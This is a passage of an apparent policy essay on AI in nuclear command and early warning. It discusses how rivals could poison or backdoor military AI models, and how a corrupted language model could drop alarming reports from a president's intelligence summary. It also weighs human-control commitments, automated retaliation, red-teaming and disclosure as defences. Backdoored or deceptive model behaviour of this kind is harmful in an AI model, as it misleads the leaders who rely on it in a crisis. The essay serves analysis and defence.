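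He also sees value in making a rival distrust its own AI, which could cause hesitation and even "strategic paralysis". His Lieber Institute article does not discuss nuclear weapons, but creating this distrust becomes much more dangerous when they are involved, because the same satellites and software may support both conventional and nuclear operations. Wehsener and colleagues warn that future systems may combine the two even more closely. A country that discovered its tank-recognition model had been poisoned might fear that its missile-warning system would be targeted next.

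Conti would limit the damage by designing backdoors to work only in clearly defined military situations. This would be difficult if the victim reused the model elsewhere, because the attacker cannot control where a poisoned model is used after it leaves the laboratory.

US nuclear policy already includes attempts to influence a rival's leaders. Cotton told the Senate that cyber and information operations "should be leveraged to influence the decisions of competitor leadership". STRATCOM was working with seven other commands on a two-year test of how to combine non-nuclear and nuclear operations, to prepare options before a crisis. The official goal of influencing leaders is close to what someone corrupting an AI adviser would want. But Cotton did not mention poisoning or any plan to corrupt a rival's AI, and influencing leaders can also mean making a threat clearer.

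The United States would be exposed to the same methods. Conti thinks it is particularly vulnerable because its military and the companies around it use open, commercial and foreign data. Hershkovitz adds that weaker states and even small groups could try poisoning data, because it is often cheap to do and expensive to find and repair.

### Which states have most to lose

The United States probably offers an attacker the most ways in, because it is adopting AI quickly, buys from many companies and publishes a great deal about its plans. Wehsener and colleagues think its nuclear command system is probably the most complicated and most advanced in the world. Yet a rival that got in would find it hard to prevent American retaliation, because so much of the US nuclear force is at sea.

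Cotton's testimony gives a rough comparison of four countries as of March 2025:

| Country | Missile submarines | Land-based missiles |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 14, providing about 70% of its day-to-day nuclear capabilities | Minuteman III missiles in silos, on constant alert |
| Russia | At least 10, able to carry more than 700 warheads | 310 long-range missiles, able to carry up to 1,200 warheads |
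| China | 6, with up to 12 missiles each | 320 new silos, probably still being filled |
| North Korea | First one planned, but unlikely within a decade | Solid-fuel missiles that need less preparation before launch |

These totals count every submarine, but only some are at sea at any time, and an attacker might be able to find some of those. North Korea gets the least protection from its submarines, so it would depend more on hiding its mobile missiles or launching them early.

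How much a country uses AI doesn't determine how much damage a deception could do. Suppose a rival has a 20% chance of giving a false all-clear to a country that uses a lot of AI, but 70% of that country's weapons would survive an attack even if the deception worked. The rival has only a 5% chance of deceiving a second country, which uses little AI, but none of that country's weapons would survive. The rival can hope to escape retaliation only from the second country, even though it is less likely to fool it.

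Using less AI protects a weaker state in some ways. A poisoned model cannot mislead a radar operator who reads the signals without AI, and an attacker has no AI software to rehearse against. An old system that few outsiders understand may also be harder to attack. Wehsener and colleagues note that many American nuclear systems are still analogue, and expect upgrades to introduce new weaknesses.

But the protection is incomplete. The KGB misled itself with a 1970s computer program, and the operators at Natanz trusted false readings from simple industrial equipment. A poorer state is also likely to have fewer kinds of sensors, so its officers may have nothing to compare a suspicious reading with, and it may have few specialists who can test foreign software. If a rival uses AI to search for weaknesses in its networks, a state without similar tools has to defend them with people alone.

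A government may also be wrong about how much AI it uses. It could ban AI from its command centre while a junior diplomat uses a foreign chatbot to summarise the news for the foreign minister. Such habits are hard for outsiders to see, but a rival that supplied the chatbot might know more about them than the government does.

How a state controls the release of its weapons also affects what an attacker could gain. Wehsener and colleagues quote the nuclear analysts Vipin Narang and Ankit Panda, who distinguish "fail-safe" command systems, in which weapons do not launch when something goes wrong, from "fail-deadly" systems, in which they may. Newer nuclear states often favor one type because they lack the equipment and reliable staff to do both well.

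Confusion in a rival's chain of command would help an attacker if the rival's system is fail-safe, but it could cause the launch the attacker hoped to prevent if the system is fail-deadly. The attacker would have to know which kind it faced, and a weaker state worried about being deceived has a reason to keep that unclear.

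## What commitments to human control cover and leave open

Four of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, the United Kingdom, France and China) have publicly said that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. How well these declarations, or human control commitments, protect a leader from corrupted advice depends on a few words that differ from one text to another.

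### From "informing" to "the decision"

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of US nuclear policy, has the broadest wording. It promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, told ChinaTalk that he had suggested a promise of this kind in mid-2021. Pentagon officials thought the idea was odd because they couldn't see why anyone would let AI make such a decision.

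France, the United Kingdom and the United States used similar words in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Informing a decision includes the work of sensors, warning centres and intelligence staff, and executing it includes sending the order and launching the missiles. As Shanahan points out, the paper does not mention AI, so the promise applies equally to older kinds of automation.

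The United States then tried to spread this wording. In February 2023 it launched a political declaration on military AI, a set of non-binding guidelines for other states to endorse. The first version included the nuclear promise, as The Independent reported at the time. The final version, which 32 states had endorsed by the start of November 2023, does not mention nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) still described the declaration as recommending a human in the loop for all nuclear decision-making.

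Even without the nuclear promise, the declaration's final text offers some protection against corrupted advice. Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the declaration covers decision support and software that combines intelligence, as well as weapons. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped to develop it. Under the declaration, states should train users to guard against automation bias, test systems throughout their working lives and let their own defence staff audit the data sources. These measures, if carried out, would protect states against data poisoning better than a promise about who orders a launch. But the declaration creates no legal obligations, and each state judges for itself what testing is appropriate.

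Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on much narrower wording in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House summary of their meeting, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", without the words "informing" or "executing". They also stressed the need to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". That phrase could cover warning systems, but it is too vague for anyone to judge whether a state has complied.

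Pranay Vaddi, the former White House arms control official, said the United States had worked for a couple of years to get a statement from China. He would not call the result an agreement, but he thought getting the same sentence into both countries' accounts of a meeting was a success. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the statement a starting point, according to the White House transcript of his briefing. He saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI, and he had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would build on the statement.

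Some descriptions of the statement go further than its text. Shanahan, for example, writes that the two leaders agreed AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or executing a launch, but the text mentions only the decision.

### What American law adds

U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual National Defense Authorization Act, makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The law lists three concerns: the working of the weapons, the checking of messages from those in command, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decisions. The second and third apply after a president has decided, and none of the three covers the information the president received beforehand.

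Early-warning networks appear only in a passage that expresses Congress's opinion and sets no policy. Congress thought AI could make these networks more secure, but asked for particular care to keep AI from making critical systems easier to compromise. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it allows AI in early warning while a human keeps the final authority. A president with that authority could still rely on a corrupted display.

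Some senators want a stricter law. A draft the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026 would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The committee left out Senator Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which was in a separate bill.

The draft had not become law by mid-November. *Defense Readout* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that the House had passed its version of the wider defence bill, but the Senate had not taken up its version since a procedural vote failed in July. Both bills will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress agrees on a final text.

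### What the US–China dialogue has produced

The United States and China agreed to a new dialogue on AI when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as planning to exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for AI incidents. The Trump administration calls the technology "super intelligence", while China calls it AI. China's account of the summit said AI "must be kept under human control", according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). That wording resembles the 2024 statement but doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

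In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China AI dialogue had begun. He said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

After Trump and Xi met in China later that month, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. But no written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding covers far more decisions than the one between Biden and Xi, but it is weaker, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

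Neither government appears to have published anything from the dialogue about warning systems or nuclear intelligence. War on the Rocks notes that the September agreement has no way to enforce or verify compliance, and suggests judging the dialogue as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that helps rivals communicate and makes each more transparent to the other.

### Three cases

If software detected an apparent attack and sent a launch order by itself, this would break the Biden–Xi commitment because no human controlled the decision. It is less clear whether a launch would break the commitment if a leader had switched the system on a week earlier with instructions to launch under certain conditions, because the leader could claim to have made the decision in advance.

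The commitment may also apply only to the start of a nuclear war. McGuire thinks a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but he expects AI to make many decisions after that, perhaps including some about further nuclear strikes. The Biden–Xi text refers to "the decision", which could mean the first one or all of them.

In the second case, a rival corrupts a state's warning software so that it misses incoming missiles. Neither government has broken the commitment, because humans controlled every decision to use nuclear weapons. The attacker's leader ordered the strike in person. The victim's leader still has full control over whether to use nuclear weapons, but does not know there is a decision to make.

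In the third case, a rival corrupts a language model so that it leaves the most alarming reports out of an intelligence summary and recommends waiting. The president reads the summary, consults advisers and decides to wait. The Biden–Xi wording does not cover this either, since a human made the decision after careful thought.

The other texts give different results:

| Text | Automated launch order | Warning system made to miss an attack | Summary slanted towards delay |
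|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Breaks the commitment | Not covered | Not covered |
| Western working paper, 2022 | Breaks the commitment | A human must be involved in the warning process | Covered only if the summary counts as "critical" |
| Political declaration, final text | General safeguards, no nuclear clause | Calls for testing and training | Calls for testing and training |
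| Section 1638 | Contrary to US policy | A general call for care | Not covered |
| Senate draft's nuclear ban | Illegal if enacted | Not covered | Not covered |

A warning centre is clearly critical to informing a decision on nuclear use, so the working paper covers the second case. The third case is harder to judge because few people would call a junior analyst's chatbot summary critical when the analyst wrote it, even if part of it later reached the president.

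Even where the working paper applies, it requires human involvement but not accurate information. An officer who reads a corrupted display and tells the president that no attack is incoming has met the requirement.

### Whether a human decision-maker reduces the exposure

There is a good argument that the commitment makes deception harder. If software could decide by itself whether to retaliate, an attacker would only need to gain access and change the output. If a person decides, the attacker also has to make that person believe the output and change their decision because of it. If each step had an even chance of success, the attack would work one time in four against the software and one time in sixteen against the person.

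A person may also know things that the software doesn't, as Petrov did when he judged that a real American attack would involve more than five missiles. McGuire also sees little benefit in automating the president's decision, because the United States has trained for the few minutes available to decide and has planned extensively for an attack that kills its leaders.

The counterargument is that people can question only the information they are shown. Suppose 50 reports arrive overnight, six of which describe warheads leaving storage, and a corrupted model summarizes only ten of the other 44. The president could question every sentence of the summary and find nothing wrong. More time would help only if someone checked the original reports.

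Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association has warned that the speed AI makes possible could weaken human oversight of both a decision and the plans behind it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clear rules about which decisions belong to humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

A person's ability to doubt and wait is most useful against a false alarm. The American promise addressed this danger. Vaddi recalled that it appeared in a paragraph of the Nuclear Posture Review about unintended escalation. But an attacker trying to prevent retaliation wants the victim to wait, so a leader's caution may help the attacker.

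The commitment to human control rules out letting software launch weapons, but it doesn't change the danger to the information. Armed forces would want AI for warning and intelligence with or without the commitment. If no state had made it, those systems would be just as exposed, and software might be able to launch weapons as well.

A commitment to human control could still make the other risks worse indirectly. Attackers who cannot exploit an automatic launch system may put more effort into corrupting advice, and governments may think they have already dealt with the problem. Shanahan believes the consensus on human control overshadows the less understood danger of false confidence in the information leaders receive. Nobody has measured whether attackers or governments respond in these ways. Sullivan saw no imminent risk of anyone handing the launch decision to AI, so the commitment probably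 removes a small danger and leaves most of the exposure to corrupted advice unchanged.

### Automatic retaliation as protection against deception

A state that fears a rival will deceive its leader could build a system that retaliates automatically, or it could authorise officers in advance to launch under certain conditions (pre-delegation). Either would make deception less useful to the rival but a mistaken launch more likely.

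Suppose a rival has an even chance of deceiving any one person. If only the president can order retaliation, the deception works half the time. If any of ten commanders can order it, and the rival has to deceive each one separately, the deception works about once in a thousand times. But if each commander has a 1% chance of launching by mistake during a crisis, the chance of at least one mistaken launch is almost 10%. The protection also depends on the commanders having separate sources of information. If all ten rely on the same corrupted feed, the state has increased the risk of a mistaken launch and gained very little protection against deception.

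An automatic system has a similar weakness. If it uses the same warning software as the president, a rival that deceives the software can hide an attack from both. To avoid this, the system would need to rely on different evidence, such as nuclear explosions or the loss of contact with the leadership, as the Soviet Perimeter system did.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, think a country might automate retaliation if it feared that a stronger nuclear power would destroy its leadership. McGuire attributes Russia's system to its leaders' distrust of their own people to carry out a launch order. A government could have both motives. Fear that a leader will receive false advice is a different motive, but it might make automation appealing for similar reasons.

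Automation could also make threats more effective. Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed more than 100 members of the UK Parliament and more than 1,000 British citizens about an imaginary crisis in 2030, in which Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervened. Some participants read that a computer would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected an intervention, and others that humans controlled the launch.

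Members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe the automated threat. Parliamentarians were nine points more likely to support backing down when the threat was automated, although on average they did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the parliamentarians may have felt less certain about a machine and less able to bargain with it.

The result for parliamentarians is fairly weak evidence. If about 50 of them read each version and opinion was evenly divided, chance alone would produce a gap of at least nine points in either direction over a third of the time. The survey tested a threat made during an invasion, not whether fear of automatic retaliation would make a rival give up a plan to deceive a leader.

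A state might get some of the benefit of an automatic launch system by pretending to have one. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that governments would not share such a system's code, for fear that an enemy would find a weakness in it. Outsiders would therefore find it extremely hard to check whether the system existed. A rival planning to mislead a president would have to consider that a launch might not depend on the president's decision.

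This conflicts with human control commitments, because a government that convincingly promises that one person will decide also shows its rivals whom to deceive. The Biden–Xi wording rules out launching by software alone, at least on a natural reading, but it allows pre-delegation because an officer is human too. A nervous state could keep the commitment and still spread launch authority among so many officers that an accident became much more likely.

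Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that nuclear-armed states strengthen their second-strike forces so that they have less reason to automate. That would also limit the harm from false reassurance. They also propose a legally binding ban on automated launch that more nuclear powers would join and write into their own laws. They accept that compliance might be impossible to verify.

### Disclosure and independent channels

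The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. A state could adopt many of these safeguards alone and benefit from them even if no rival could check, so verification matters less than it does for missile limits. But a rival that could confirm the safeguards would have less reason to fear a launch by mistake.

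Shanahan's proposed disclosure rule for nuclear assessments would mainly protect against slanted summaries. A reader who knew a model had written a summary could ask which reports it left out. Officials could also see when two papers agreed only because the same model had helped write both.

A simple label would lose its value once most papers carried one. A more useful disclosure would name the model, list the documents it had read and mark the passages it had written. This would take analysts time and might lead officials to dismiss a correct warning because a machine helped write it. It would also fail if an analyst didn't know that a source had used AI. A rival could not check whether staff were labelling their work honestly. The political declaration's audit rule has the same limit because, as Steene and Jenks explain, it is meant for a state's own defence personnel, not outsiders.

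An independent channel would protect against a corrupted warning system by giving officers sensor data that had not passed through the AI. In its 2024 brief, the Arms Control Association recommends a related measure, in which states separate early-warning systems from the systems that authorise a launch and have a person carry information from one to the other. That would prevent a false alarm from causing an automatic launch. But if the warning system wrongly shows nothing, the person has nothing to pass on. To catch a hidden attack, someone has to look at the radar and infrared data directly.

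The main cost is keeping people who can still do this, because crews who let software read the signals every day will lose practice. The state would have to pay for training and equipment that seem unnecessary most of the time. The Senate draft would require the Pentagon to study how AI affects essential military skills. Checking also takes time, and Vaddi thought even the few minutes AI might save would matter a great deal to a president.

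For political intelligence, the equivalent would be a team of analysts who read original documents without AI, though they could read only a sample. Suppose a model processes 5,000 documents a day and the team reads 250 chosen at random. If the model had suppressed 20 important reports that day, the team would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one. The chance would rise over several days if the model kept suppressing reports, so this check suits a slow crisis much better than a fast one.

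A rival could see a state's large radars in satellite images, but it could not see whether officers looked at the raw data. It would know even less about a team of analysts in an office.

### Rules for doubt and delay

The 2022 working paper also promised procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action" in a crisis. A government could make this promise more specific by forbidding a launch on warning if all the evidence of an attack had passed through AI. It could also require a call to the crew of at least one sensor before anyone briefed the president on launch options.

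These rules would protect against false alarms, but an attacker could exploit them by creating enough doubt to keep the victim waiting. The rules therefore need to make officers treat an all-clear as sceptically as an alarm. If a warning system went quiet during a crisis, or its output disagreed with another source, officers could send more submarines to sea and move the leader's successors to safe places while they investigated. These steps would preserve the country's ability to retaliate and would not require launching anything.

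Waiting would be most dangerous for states with vulnerable missiles, which might lose them while officers checked. A rival could not verify a secret rule about when to wait, but it could see some of the forces that make waiting possible. A promise to wait is more believable from a state whose submarines patrol regularly than from one that keeps all its missiles in silos. However, sending submarines to sea could also look like preparation for war.

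### Testing by hostile teams

Shanahan wants red teams, which try to defeat a system as an enemy would, to examine the nuclear command system and the conventional and intelligence systems around it. He also wants studies that map the ways AI could influence a decision, from the most likely to the most dangerous. Experts from technology companies and universities would take part.

Testing could expose weaknesses in warning software and tools for writing summaries. The red team could plant documents, imitate a sensor fault or secretly alter a model, then record whether anyone noticed. Testing people along with the software matters, because an error that is harmless in the laboratory may mislead a tired officer in a command centre.

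Finding no successful attack would still prove little about methods the team had not tried. If an attack succeeded 1% of the time, a team that tried it 300 times would still have about a 5% chance of never seeing it succeed. Laboratory experiments have shown that ordinary tests can also miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger. Shanahan calls exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient, because no simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

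Red teams need money, skilled staff and access to secret systems, and their findings would be valuable to a spy. The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's independent testing office responsible for checking military AI against "adaptive adversaries". But the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang.

Governments would not show rivals their red teams' results, but they might share general methods, such as how many testers to use or how to record a near miss. The United States and China could do this in their dialogue, since Bessent said the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models. A rival would learn that testing took place, but not whether the weaknesses had been fixed.

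### Promises not to interfere

Disclosure, independent channels, delay and testing all make the victim harder to deceive. A mutual promise not to interfere with nuclear command would be meant to prevent the attack itself. It could form part of a code of conduct like the one Crawford proposes for NC3 in *The need for an international law informed code of conduct*. Crawford models the code on an existing one against the spread of missiles and suggests 15 rules to prevent wrongful nuclear launches.

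The protection a promise offered would depend on how it defined nuclear command. A promise covering only NC3 networks would forbid tampering with a warning display, but not with a chatbot in a foreign ministry, a software supplier or a public website that a model learns from. Extending the promise to all of these would make it hard to define, because it could then forbid ordinary propaganda and much of what intelligence agencies do.

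Spying is the hardest part to settle. Each side wants to know whether the other is preparing to attack, and could find out by entering the other's command network. Software planted to collect information there could also let an intruder alter it. If a promise allowed spying, the victim would have to guess what an intruder intended. A ban on all intrusion would be clearer, but each state would have to give up a possible source of warning.

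A stronger state might also want to keep an advantage it expected to need in a war. Vaddi made this point about technology for tracking submarines. The United States wants its rivals to have stable second-strike forces in peacetime, but in a nuclear war it would want to find and destroy those forces, so it would want to keep the technology. The same reasoning could apply to tools for disrupting an enemy's command system.

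A rival would have nothing to count to verify compliance. The victim might discover an intrusion years later or not at all, and false documents planted on the public web might never be traced to a government. Still, a clear promise would make a discovered intrusion harder to excuse as routine spying, which could deter a government worried about getting caught.

The planned US–China incident channel might help if one side accidentally disrupted the other's systems and wanted to say so quickly. It would be less useful against deliberate corruption. If Chinese officers found foreign software in their warning network and asked Washington about it, US officials would probably deny planting it, whether or not the United States had done so.
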